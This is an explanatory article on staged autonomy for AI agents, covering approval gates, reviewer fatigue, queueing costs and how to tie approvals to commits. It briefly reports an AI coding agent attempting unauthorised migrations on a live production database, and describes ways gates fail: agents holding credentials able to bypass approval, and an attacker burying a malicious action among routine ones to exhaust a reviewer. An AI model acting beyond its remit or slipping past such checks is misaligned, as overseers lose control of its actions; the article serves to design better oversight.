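# Speed and capability costs of staged autonomy for AI agents

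## What it means to stage and gate an agent's work

Under staged autonomy, an AI agent acts freely within each stage of a task but must pass a gate before it starts the next. The gate lets a person or program inspect the agent's work while there is still time to stop it. Companies use staged autonomy where an agent's mistakes would be hard to repair, such as in databases, payment systems and messages to customers. It also makes the agent slower, and people who build and deploy agents disagree about how much delay the protection is worth.

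An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and information technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that there is no single agreed definition. Most descriptions include some independent planning over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and begins again. An agent with access to a mail server can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot drafts one for the user to send. The harness is the software that runs the loop and carries out the model's requests. Gates are usually built into the harness because it can hold back an action that the model has proposed.

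A stage is a stretch of work that an agent carries out without further permission and that ends with something to inspect. *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026) describes a staged method for programming courses. A coding agent works through a whole phase without approval for each action and produces specifications, design decisions or test results that developers can read and correct before the next phase builds on them.

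A gate is a point at which the harness holds an action, or a batch of work, until a person or a program allows it. The gate usually comes before a commit, when prepared work takes effect outside the protected workspace. The term "commit" comes from databases, where a program can prepare a group of changes and then either commit them all or abandon them all. *POLAR* (2026) surveys several recent systems that treat an agent's work in the same way. Programmers also use "commit" to mean saving a version of source code to a project's history, but that step is usually easy to undo. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives a source code commit as an example of a reversible action, and contrasts it with an agent sending control commands to an industrial chemical process.

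An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with great effort or expense, such as sending a payment or deleting data that has no backup. Sources differ on which actions count as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) puts some actions in a middle category called "compensable": nobody can unsend an email, but the sender can follow it with a correction, and a traveller can cancel a booked ticket for a fee. IMDA lists sending communications as irreversible, along with payments and permanent deletion. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) also treats anything deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting a message does not make people who have read it forget it. A company that takes this stricter view will want a gate in front of every outgoing message. The stricter view is persuasive for a message that discloses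 something private, but rather less so for one that gives the wrong delivery date.

### An example: migrating a customer database

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database layout, which stores each customer's name in two fields instead of one. Many customers have opened more than one account, and the retailer wants the agent to merge these. No customer may lose an order history or a request not to receive marketing.

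The agent first reads the structure of the old database, which changes nothing, and writes a plan and a script to make the changes. It then rehearses by running the script on a copy of the data in a sandbox, a confined workspace where its actions cannot affect outside systems. If the script wipes a column by mistake, the agent restores the copy and tries again without involving anyone else. Once the script runs cleanly, the agent produces a list of differences: the number of records before and after, the accounts it merged, a sample of old and new records side by side, and every record the script could not convert. At the gate, the engineer responsible for the database reads the list and approves the migration, refuses it, or sends it back with corrections. The agent runs the script on the live system only after approval, and that run is the commit.

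The danger of skipping the gate is real. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about its coding agent, lists attempted migrations against a live production database among past incidents. Anthropic attributes them to a model that took more initiative than its user intended.

A backup does not remove the need for a gate. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a system exactly: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must have the authority to write it back unaided, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A live customer database will seldom meet the last condition for long. In one of their tests, a tool created a table in a small database, another user added a row to it, and the experimenters undid the tool's action by deleting the table. The database looked exactly as it had at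 the start, but the deletion had also removed the other user's row. The retailer would face the same problem on a larger scale. By the afternoon customers have placed new orders, and restoring last night's backup would erase them along with the faulty migration. Restoring the backup also wouldn't undo any emails the system had sent customers about their merged accounts.

In another of their tests, a tool for changing database records had already made its changes permanent by the time it reported back, so a later command to cancel them had no effect. A gate placed after the tool's reply would have come too late. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that the system save a snapshot before every destructive action, which would help with files and databases under the operator's control. For emails and calls to other companies' services, the design relies on human approval instead.

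### Why effects need inspection before they are final

The case for staging is that the retailer can enforce its rule about marketing requests only if someone can see a breach before its effects are final. Afterwards, it can apologise and repair what it can, but the rule has already failed. The prospect of discipline helps prevent breaches by employees, but nobody should rely on it to restrain a software agent. Reviewing a run afterwards can still improve the next one.

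Long tasks make the problem worse because their effects appear late and in many places. If the script drops the marketing requests, the error has no visible effect on the day of the migration. The breach is discovered weeks later, when the marketing department sends a newsletter to people who had refused it. By then, billing, customer support and accounts may all have copied the faulty records. At the gate, the same error would appear as one line in a list of differences.

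Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made the general argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). If a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete, he argued, anyone who uses it had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Staging relaxes that demand, because the retailer can check the results while they are still provisional and need not foresee every error in its instruction. It may even discover that the instruction itself was wrong, for example when the list of merged accounts turns out to include married couples who share an email address.

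Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment, applied a version of this reasoning to advanced AI in *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, an essay online by November 2023. DWIM stands for "do what I mean", and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In a comment below the essay, Herd proposes that the AI infer what its user means, then check with the user if it estimates that the consequences would pass a threshold the user has set, or if it has conflicting readings of the request. The AI might learn a user's habits over time, but Herd would not relax the check on consequential plans much. He later called the idea "do what I mean and check". By May 2025, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he had become less confident that instruction-following would be easy to achieve and more confident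 that developers would aim for it.

Unlike a gate, Herd's proposal leaves it to the AI to estimate the consequences and decide when to ask, so an AI that badly underestimates them will not ask. A gate in the harness holds the migration script whether or not the agent has noticed anything wrong.

Holding the script achieves little if the reviewer cannot judge it. Checkability is how well a reviewer can tell, before the effects become final, whether the work follows the instruction. The engineer has a good chance of spotting the missing marketing requests in a readable list of differences, but not in thousands of lines of raw log. Even a good list has gaps, because rehearsing the script on a copy shows what happens to the records but may show nothing about the other systems that read them.

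### Kinds of gate

In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build agents, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) find three common ways to time human involvement. With approval before an action, the agent waits for a decision on the migration. With review after an action, the agent acts and a person then examines the result, which suits the rehearsal because mistakes there do no harm. With escalation, the agent works on its own and stops for a person only if a warning sign appears, such as a sudden fall in the number of records. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes escalation, which depends on a condition, from a checkpoint, which stops the work at a fixed step however good the work looks. Escalation therefore interrupts people less, but it relies on somebody having chosen the right warning signs.

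Operators commonly combine these arrangements with a sandbox. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the sandbox limits where the coding agent can write and whether it can reach the network, while the approval policy determines when it must ask to exceed those limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations with finer-grained permissions. The agent may freely read logs and edit files in the user's project folders, but it needs approval to submit a computation or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory. The system gates those writes partly because they could change the agent's own permission settings and so disable the gate.

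At a human gate, a person makes the decision. The engineer may know something that nobody wrote down, such as that the finance department closes its books that night. But reviewers pay less attention as requests for approval accumulate, which is called approval fatigue. IMDA suggests watching for reviewers who almost never refuse or who answer very quickly. It also advises keeping requests short, making the risk plain, and refusing by default when no supervisor can be reached.

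At an automated gate, fixed rules, tests or another AI model decide whether an action goes ahead. In the migration, a rule could refuse any script that deletes a table, a test could compare order totals before and after, and a second model could check the script against the retailer's instruction, as some commercial approval software now does. IMDA favours fixed rules for higher-risk actions and models for risks that are hard to define in advance. Any gate can stop a harmless action (a false block) or let a harmful one through (a miss). The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions stopped, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions let through.

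Gates also differ in what the agent does while a decision is pending. Some stop it until an answer comes. Others let it continue on different work, so while the engineer reads the differences, the agent might adapt the retailer's website to the new layout, still inside the sandbox. If the engineer then rejects the layout, the agent has wasted that effort but harmed nothing. This is tolerable because, as Zhai and colleagues explain, an agent can easily absorb a late correction as long as everything it has done since is reversible, but no amount of planning helps once it has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with the correction. A refusal need not end the work. When Anthropic's automated gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, and repeated refusals bring in a person.

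### Two meanings of staged autonomy

The phrase can also describe autonomy that expands over the life of a deployment, and the two uses are easy to confuse. GitLab, which makes software-development tools, describes autonomy that "widens in stages". The agent begins by making suggestions, later acts with approval, and eventually runs by itself while people handle exceptions. Each move to the next stage depends on a success rate set in advance. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar progression, from assisted agents to "governed autonomy", and also ties it to demonstrated reliability.

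Those stages span months of an agent's deployment, whereas the stages in the database example divide a single job and apply even to an agent with an excellent record. The two kinds of staging are connected in practice, since a company that has watched many clean migrations may remove a gate from the next one. But the delays and lost capability at issue here arise within the task, each time the work reaches a gate.

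### The four costs

Gates add latency (the time from the start of a task, or from a request for approval, to its completion) because finished work sits idle until somebody answers. Human gates also limit throughput, the amount of work completed per unit of time, to what the available reviewers can read. Gates slow parallel work when several agents must wait for the same decision. Some tasks become infeasible, either because they need a response faster than any reviewer can give or because they depend on live systems that the agent may not touch.

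## The case that waiting for people wastes what agents offer

Some agent developers argue that stopping often for human approval uses up most of the time an agent saves. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) make this argument about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. By default, Codex must ask before it acts outside its sandbox, and many of its requests are for routine network calls or short scripts. They write that a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" for such permission. The restrictions also often make long background sessions impossible.

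In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions, or about one in fourteen, reached outside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of those would have interrupted someone. The ratio varies with the kind of work and the sandbox's settings.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue that waiting for approval makes users less safe. Frustrated users switch to a mode in which the sandbox enforces nothing, or they write standing permissions that are far too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost any program the agent might write. Others, through inexperience or approval fatigue, approve commands they do not understand. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that too many requests can lower the quality of review. If that is right, a company that keeps adding approval gates may end up less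 protected.

### Why systems that act outperform systems that advise

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a broader case against relying on people to approve and carry out an AI system's recommendations. The essay responds to a proposal for "tool AI" by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool AI works out which action would best serve a goal and shows the answer to a person, as a navigation app lists routes and lets the driver pick one, whereas an agent takes the action itself. An agent that needs human approval before every action is close to being a tool, so much of Gwern's criticism applies to it too.

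The economic argument is that people usually want results rather than advice. A traveller wants to arrive, and an investor wants the profit rather than a tip that is good for a few microseconds. Once the machine is fast, the person who approves its choices becomes the slowest part of the process. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading program needs to reach a decision, no improvement to the program can more than double the speed of its decisions. Gwern argues that no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop, and mentions Knight Capital, a firm that suffered an automated trading debacle. That case also shows the risk of removing people, since losses may mount before anyone finds the fault.

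The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a slip of the mouse. But chess has an agreed measure of success, which the program can pursue without help. The retailer's engineer knows things about what the retailer wants that a stronger agent does not automatically know.

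Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its next experiment learns more per data point than one given a fixed set of data. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip anything, so a record of its movements teaches almost nothing about gripping. The arm has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, first learned to predict the moves of human players, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

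Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can match the tool when acting doesn't help and beat it when acting does. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act. It also covers only performance, not the risk of harm. Free access to the retailer's live database gives an agent more ways to succeed, but also more ways to destroy the records.

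The argument about learning is weaker against staged autonomy than against Karnofsky's proposal. Many of the actions that Gwern lists, such as choosing which training examples to study, happen inside the computer, where no sensible operator would put a gate. AlphaGo's games against itself were of this kind, and an agent under staged autonomy can explore in the same way within a stage. Gates slow its learning only when it needs information from outside the sandbox. For example, an agent that writes marketing emails can find out which wording customers answer only by sending some, and if a person must approve each message, the agent has to wait before every trial. Gwern also expects agents to win commercially, but the essay's reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will.

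### The arithmetic of waiting

The time a task takes is the machine's working time plus the number of gates multiplied by the mean wait at each one:

*total time* = *machine time* + *number of gates* × *mean wait*

Suppose an agent has 60 minutes of work to do and waits 5 minutes at each of 12 gates, so the task takes 120 minutes. If the company switches to an agent that works ten times as fast, the work takes 6 minutes but the waiting still takes 60. The task now takes 66 minutes, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even an agent that worked instantly would have to wait the full hour, so a faster agent can at most halve the total time.

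This is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If work that takes up a fraction *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In the example, *p* is one half and *s* is 10. The law also explains why the complaint has grown louder as agents have improved. Waiting took up half of the total time with the slow agent, but it takes up 91 per cent with the fast one.

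Some work would need a very large number of approval gates. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that autonomous agents run by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, completed 700 experiments in two days. If a person had spent 2 minutes approving each experiment, the approvals would have taken more than 23 of those 48 hours. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, Karpathy tells researchers that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck", but he limits this advice to work with an objective measure of success and expects weaker results elsewhere. Failed experiments in work with an objective measure are also easy to discard, so the case for gating each one was already weak.

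### One reviewer and many agents

The wait at a gate depends on how many agents share the reviewer. A reviewer who needs 2 minutes per request can clear 30 an hour. Seven agents that each send 4 an hour stay just under that limit, but their requests will still sometimes wait because they arrive unevenly. Three may come together after ten quiet minutes, and the reviewer cannot use those minutes to get ahead.

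The simplest model of such a line is the M/M/1 queue. In this model, requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, review times vary at random around their mean, and one reviewer takes the requests in order. The mean time from request to decision is 1 / (*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is the number of requests the reviewer can clear in an hour and *λ* is the number that arrive. If the reviewer can clear 30 requests an hour and six agents send 24, the mean time is a sixth of an hour, or 10 minutes. A seventh agent raises arrivals to 28 an hour and the mean time to 30 minutes. An eighth raises arrivals to 32 an hour, which is more than the reviewer can clear, so the line grows without limit.

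Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version, in which review times can follow any pattern. The mean wait before the review begins is

*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × *mean review time*

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *c*² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. The M/M/1 queue has a *c*² of 1. Suppose instead that nine requests in ten take 40 seconds and the tenth takes 14 minutes. The mean is still 2 minutes, but *c*² is now 4, and with six agents the mean time to clearance rises from 10 minutes to 22. An agent's requests may well vary this much, since a reviewer can judge a request to fetch a web page in seconds but has to read a migration script. Bartolucci and Vivo also derive that a reviewer with a long queue will rationally check less and let through drafts they would have examined on a quieter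 day. This result is theoretical, but it fits what OpenAI saw its users do.

Both formulas overstate the delay for agents that stop while they wait, because a stopped agent sends no further requests and so new requests arrive more slowly as the line grows. LINDO Systems' *Machine Repairman Model* describes the standard correction, named after a factory where machines break down and wait for a repairer. New breakdowns become rarer once a large share of the machines are already waiting. The table applies the correction to agents that work for an average of 15 minutes between requests, with the same mean review time of 2 minutes as before.

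| Number of agents | Mean time to clearance, simple queue | Mean time to clearance if agents stop while they wait | Agents at work at any moment, on average, if they stop while they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 4.8 |
| 7 | 30 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 5.4 |
| 8 | grows without limit | 5.2 minutes | 5.9 |
| 12 | grows without limit | 10 minutes | 7.2 |
| 20 | grows without limit | 25 minutes | 7.5 |

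Adding a seventh or eighth agent does much less harm than the simple model implies, but output still has a ceiling. With twelve agents, the reviewer is busy almost all the time, and each further agent mostly lengthens the line for review. Twenty agents complete as much work as seven and a half agents that never wait.

Robotics researchers found the same limit long before coding agents existed. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood gave that name to the number of robots one person can operate at once. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a robot can stay active after an instruction divided by the time the operator must spend on it. With fifteen minutes of activity and two minutes of operator time, fan-out is again 7.5. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more accurate model that accounts more fully for the human operator.

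Companies that use many agents also describe this ceiling. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that human code review became "a new bottleneck" as engineers across the company pushed more code, an effect it compares to Amdahl's law. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a small team at OpenAI that had Codex write every line of an internal product and then ran short of people to check the results. In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, a product executive at the software company Gearset imagines a team whose agents raise its output from ten changes to 40, and points out that the changes may just queue somewhere else. All three companies sell agents or tools for managing agents' output, so they have a commercial interest in fewer human checks. That is more reason to doubt their remedies than their account of where work piles up.

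### Parallel work that stops

When one agent waits for approval, other agents may have to wait too. Suppose the retailer puts four agents on its migration. One converts the customer records, and the others adapt the website, the billing system and the support desk's software to the new layout. If none of them can continue until the engineer approves the layout, a 30-minute wait leaves all four idle, wasting two hours of agent time. It delays the project by at most 30 minutes, and by less if some other part was going to take longer anyway.

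Work can also go out of date while it waits for review. While the list of differences waits for the engineer, new customers register and another developer adds a column to the old database. The list no longer describes what the script would do, so the agent has to rehearse the migration and ask again, which adds to the reviewer's load. In the simple queue with six agents, 24 new requests arrive every hour. If one request in four goes out of date each time it waits, the reviewer receives 32 requests an hour, including repeats, and can clear only 30. As waits grow longer, more work goes out of date, which lengthens the waits further.

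The longest single delays happen at night, when agents can work but most reviewers are asleep, so measuring waits only during office hours would miss them. Lopopolo regularly sees Codex spend six hours or more on one task, often overnight. If an agent reaches a gate at 11 p.m. and the engineer answers at 7 a.m., that one request delays the task by eight hours. In the earlier example, if 11 of the 12 gates take 5 minutes each and the other falls overnight, 60 minutes of work takes 595 minutes, or almost ten hours.

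### Correcting mistakes afterwards

Lopopolo's team responded by removing most of the gates that could block a change from entering the shared code. Human review is optional. When agents produce far more than people can read, he writes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the policy would be irresponsible where output is low.

The policy also depends on being able to undo a bad change, which a team can usually do with the source code of an internal test version but not with live customer records. Even correcting code took time, and at one point the team spent every Friday cleaning up the agents' poor work, until it automated much of the cleanup.

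Willison (2026) quotes a blunter objection from Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi. Zechner argues that a person can introduce only so many mistakes into a program in a day. A large group of agents has no such limit, so small mistakes compound, and people who have taken themselves out of the loop do not know it is happening. On this view, slow human review also limits how fast errors build up.

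Human time alone gives a rough way to choose between the two positions. A 2-minute review saves time overall if it prevents an hour of repair more often than once in 30 requests. This calculation counts repair time but not harm to customers. Bartolucci and Vivo's model includes the same trade-off, because errors that escape review return to the same team as more work. However fast the AI produces its draft, it relieves an overloaded team only if the review and expected repairs together take less human time than doing the job by hand. By this measure, changes to a billing system will often justify a 2-minute review, but requests to fetch a web page rarely will.

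### How much depends on the assumptions

The 1.8 figure comes from putting a gate after every five minutes of work. With one gate instead of 12, the slow agent takes 65 minutes and the fast one takes 11, so the gain is 5.9 times. The same reviewer can also keep more agents at work, up to 30, if each agent asks once an hour rather than four times.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the task stays the same size, whereas companies often give a faster agent more to do. Suppose the task grows tenfold, to 600 minutes of work for the slow agent and 60 for the fast one. If there are still 12 gates, the slow agent takes 660 minutes and the fast one 120, a gain of 5.5 times. If the number of gates also grows tenfold, to 120, the gain falls back to 1.8 times. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether the operator places gates after every so many actions or only at a few important decisions. But with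 only 12 gates, each review would cover ten times as much work, and the reviewer could hardly finish it in the same 5 minutes without a very good summary.

The assumption of a single reviewer is easier to relax, but extra reviewers cost money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises operators to set a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, to slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. In the simple queue, a second reviewer cuts the mean time to clearance for eight agents to just under 3 minutes, and a reviewer in another time zone could answer the overnight request. But the two reviewers would each be busy only a little over half the time, so the company would be paying them partly to be available. Paying for more reviewers may not be enough, either. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the real limit is often a small group of senior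 people or specialists, and the retailer may have only one engineer who understands the old database.

The argument also relies on the assumption that agents do nothing useful while they wait. An idle agent matters less than an idle employee because it makes no calls to its model and so costs very little. The delay hurts mainly when somebody needs the result. An agent can often carry on in a sandbox or start another task, but it then keeps sending requests. The waiting lines in the table were short because agents stopped while they waited. If the operator gives agents new work during every wait, the line behaves like the simple queue again, and with eight agents it grows without limit. The operator then has to cap each agent's undecided requests, and an agent that reaches the cap sits idle until one is decided.

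## The case for human approval only at steps that cannot be undone

Many of these delays come from requiring approval for actions that didn't need it. The alternative is to let the agent act freely where mistakes are easy to reverse, and to require a person's approval only before steps that cannot be undone.

Under this policy, the retailer's agent could rehearse the migration any number of times without approval. The engineer would decide only before the script runs on the live records and before the system emails customers about their merged accounts.

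Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already follows part of this logic. According to Anthropic, in auto mode, tools that only read or search run without a check. Edits to files inside the user's project also run unchecked, because version control keeps the earlier versions and the user can review the changes later. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project must first pass an automated check.

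### What a check is worth

A human gate pays for itself when

*chance of harm* × *loss* × *chance of catching it* > *cost of the delay and the reviewer's attention*

Suppose one migration in a thousand would go badly wrong, a bad one would cost the retailer $50,000, and the engineer would catch 80 per cent of the bad ones. Each check then saves an average of 0.001 × $50,000 × 0.8, or $40. If the engineer's time costs $90 an hour and each minute of delay costs the project $1, a 5-minute wait that includes 2 minutes of reading costs $3 for the engineer's time and $5 for the delay, or $8 in total, which is a fifth of what the check saves.

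Requiring human approval before the rehearsal would mean checking the same script for the same mistakes, at a cost of $8. But a failed rehearsal wastes perhaps $5 of computing, so the check would save less than a cent on average. Reversibility matters here because it reduces the loss from a mistake.

The chance of harm is the hardest number to estimate. A company would need to watch several thousand migrations to measure a rate of one in a thousand, and if the true rate is one in ten thousand, the check is worth only $4, less than it costs. The size of the loss is usually easier to judge. Requiring approval only for irreversible steps is therefore a practical shortcut, since it sorts actions roughly by loss and needs no estimate of how often they go wrong. This rule sometimes requires approval unnecessarily, such as for a harmless email about a delivery date.

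The formula can also favour running the migration unchecked, because an overnight wait of eight hours costs $480 at the same rate. The retailer would do better to reduce that cost by scheduling the run for the morning or giving the agent other work while it waits. Customers also bear some of the harm when their marketing opt-outs are lost, so a retailer that counts only its own losses will place too few gates.

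### How the value falls with attention

The value of a check is proportional to the chance that the reviewer catches the harm. If the engineer catches 40 per cent of bad migrations instead of 80, each check is worth $20. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers stopped about 17 per cent of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At those rates the check would be worth $8.50 and then $2.50, against a cost of $8. The testers were not working on their own projects, and an engineer reviewing migrations on a familiar database may well do better.

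Approval requests all draw on the same reviewer's attention, so unnecessary requests can make the necessary reviews less effective. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, each with a one in a thousand chance of causing a loss. The loss would be $50,000 for five of the actions and $50 for each of the other 95. If an engineer reviews only the five and catches 80 per cent of the harm, the reviews prevent an expected loss of $200 that day. If the engineer reviews all 100 and attention drops so far that the catch rate is 20 per cent, they prevent about $51. At two minutes per review, the engineer spends 200 minutes instead of 10 and prevents about a quarter as much loss.

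Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simulation around this effect. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. The agent may carry out actions that score below a threshold, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one:

*reliability after n reviews* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

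With a capacity *C* of 25, reliability falls to 60 per cent by the 45th review and reaches its floor of 20 per cent at the 65th. With a lower threshold, the guard lets fewer dangerous actions through, but the reviewer tires and lets more through. Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions to find what share the guard should send to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
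|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action was less safe than reviewing only some at all three capacities. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The best shares of actions to review are also a poor guide to ordinary work, because Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous enough to need approval or a block, whereas an agent's everyday actions are mostly harmless. The model supports asking for approval of only some actions, but it does not show that an operator should ask only about irreversible ones.

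An attacker could exploit the same fatigue. In a second simulation, with a capacity of 25, Turan hid one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 routine actions got the malicious one through 40 per cent of the time. When the guard sent 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100.

Choosing which actions need approval also involves judgement. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three reviewer roles. As the "pragmatic" reviewer it called 87 safe, and as the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers with different tolerance for risk could easily disagree in the same way. A company therefore needs to settle the list of these actions in advance rather than leave the choice to whoever is on duty.

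### Prompts and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, up from 93 per cent in an earlier article. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic thinks many people click through the prompts by reflex and look harder at plans.

That reading is plausible. A plan describes the work in terms the user can compare with what they wanted, and a single plan may cover dozens of commands. The retailer's engineer could easily object to a plan that says "merge all accounts with the same email address", because married couples may share one. The same decision is much harder to spot in a database command halfway through the job. If people engage with such decisions, a few of them may give an operator better oversight than a hundred prompts.

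The two percentages do not prove it, though. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, so a high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It does not report whether the rejected plans were bad. Plans are more a matter of taste than commands are, so users may have rejected many because they preferred another design or had changed their minds. Anthropic also has a product to promote, since the article announces that an automated gate will replace most of these prompts by default.

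Even a careful reading of the plan cannot replace the approval step before the live run. The engineer approves the plan before the script exists, so they cannot yet check whether the script follows it. The script may drop marketing requests even if the plan was to keep them all.

Too many permission prompts can lead users to turn them all off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts, including the ones that matter. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which is close to requiring approval only at irreversible steps.

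### Whether people should control every consequential step

A stricter position would keep people in control of every consequential step, whatever the delay. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) provide arguments for it in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, although they oppose only full autonomy. They rank AI systems on five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to an agent that writes and runs new code. They then consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They find that some benefits grow with autonomy, including help for users and, if the system is accurate, efficiency, but so do risks to privacy, safety and security. They conclude that the more control users give up, the more risk people face.

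Critics' most serious objection to requiring approval only for irreversible steps is that steps that look safe individually can combine into something harmful. Suppose a retailer's agent copies customer records into a folder for testing, and a week later makes the folder public so that a contractor can download a template from it. Each step can be reversed, but together they publish the customers' addresses, which nobody can take back. Even if the retailer requires approval for the second step, the engineer reviewing it may see only a request to share a folder of templates.

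A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody notices the mistake in time. An agent might make hundreds of small changes to pricing rules, each easy to undo. By the time someone finds the faulty one, customers may have paid the wrong price for a month. A person reviewing every consequential step could catch the mistake on the first day.

These arguments are good reasons to classify actions by their effects in the current circumstances rather than by command name. For example, making a folder public needs approval if it contains customer records, but not if it is empty. The engineer also needs to see what the folder contains. For slow-moving errors, such as those in the pricing rules, a weekly review after the fact may be enough if the retailer can afford to refund a week of mistakes.

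Reviewers have limited attention, which makes it hard to review every consequential step well. A company could hire enough reviewers to keep each of them alert, and it should where lives are at stake. Under the placement rule, a very large potential loss justifies an approval gate even when harm is unlikely and the delay is expensive. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and that people exposed the false alarm by comparing different warning systems. This case also supports requiring approval only at irreversible steps, since people had independent evidence to judge such a step. The two policies differ on steps whose harm is moderate and repairable, where the extra reviews are hard to justify.

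Mitchell and colleagues oppose *full* autonomy, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, but they do not ask for approval of every step. They favour semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. A coding agent writes and runs code, but a sandbox and a gate before the commit are the kind of constraints they have in mind. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion from a different definition. For them, a fully autonomous system can develop its own objectives and operates without responsible human oversight. The retailer's agent does neither. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) adds that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a company can let a very capable agent act freely in the sandbox and give it no autonomy at the live database.

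### Tying an approval to what the reviewer saw

With fewer gates, each one matters more. A gate before the live run protects the retailer only if the agent cannot bypass it and the script that runs is the one the engineer approved. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems guarantee neither. The reviewer clicks "approve" in a separate window while the agent holds the password, so the agent could act without approval. A log entry that "Alice approved" does not identify which version of the work she saw.

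Their design stores the approval as part of the job and checks it at the moment of the commit. For the retailer's migration, it would work as follows:

1. When the job starts, a program outside the agent's control fixes the version of the company's approval policy that applies. It also fixes which earlier decisions count. These come from a ledger, a record to which programs can add entries but which they cannot rewrite.
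2. A validator examines the planned steps and confirms that every route to the live database passes through the required gate.
3. At the gate, the engineer sees a fixed bundle of evidence, such as the script, the test results and the list of differences. The system stores this bundle and computes a hash of the script, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
4. The engineer approves, edits or rejects the script. The system adds the decision to the ledger, together with the engineer's identity, the evidence and the policy version.
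5. A small program called the commit adapter, which alone holds the database password, compares the ledger entry with the script that is about to run. It checks that the job went through the right gate, that the decision falls under the policy and ledger state fixed at the start, and that the script's hash matches the approved one. If the system has reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, the adapter also checks that the policy allows it. If any check fails, the script does not run.

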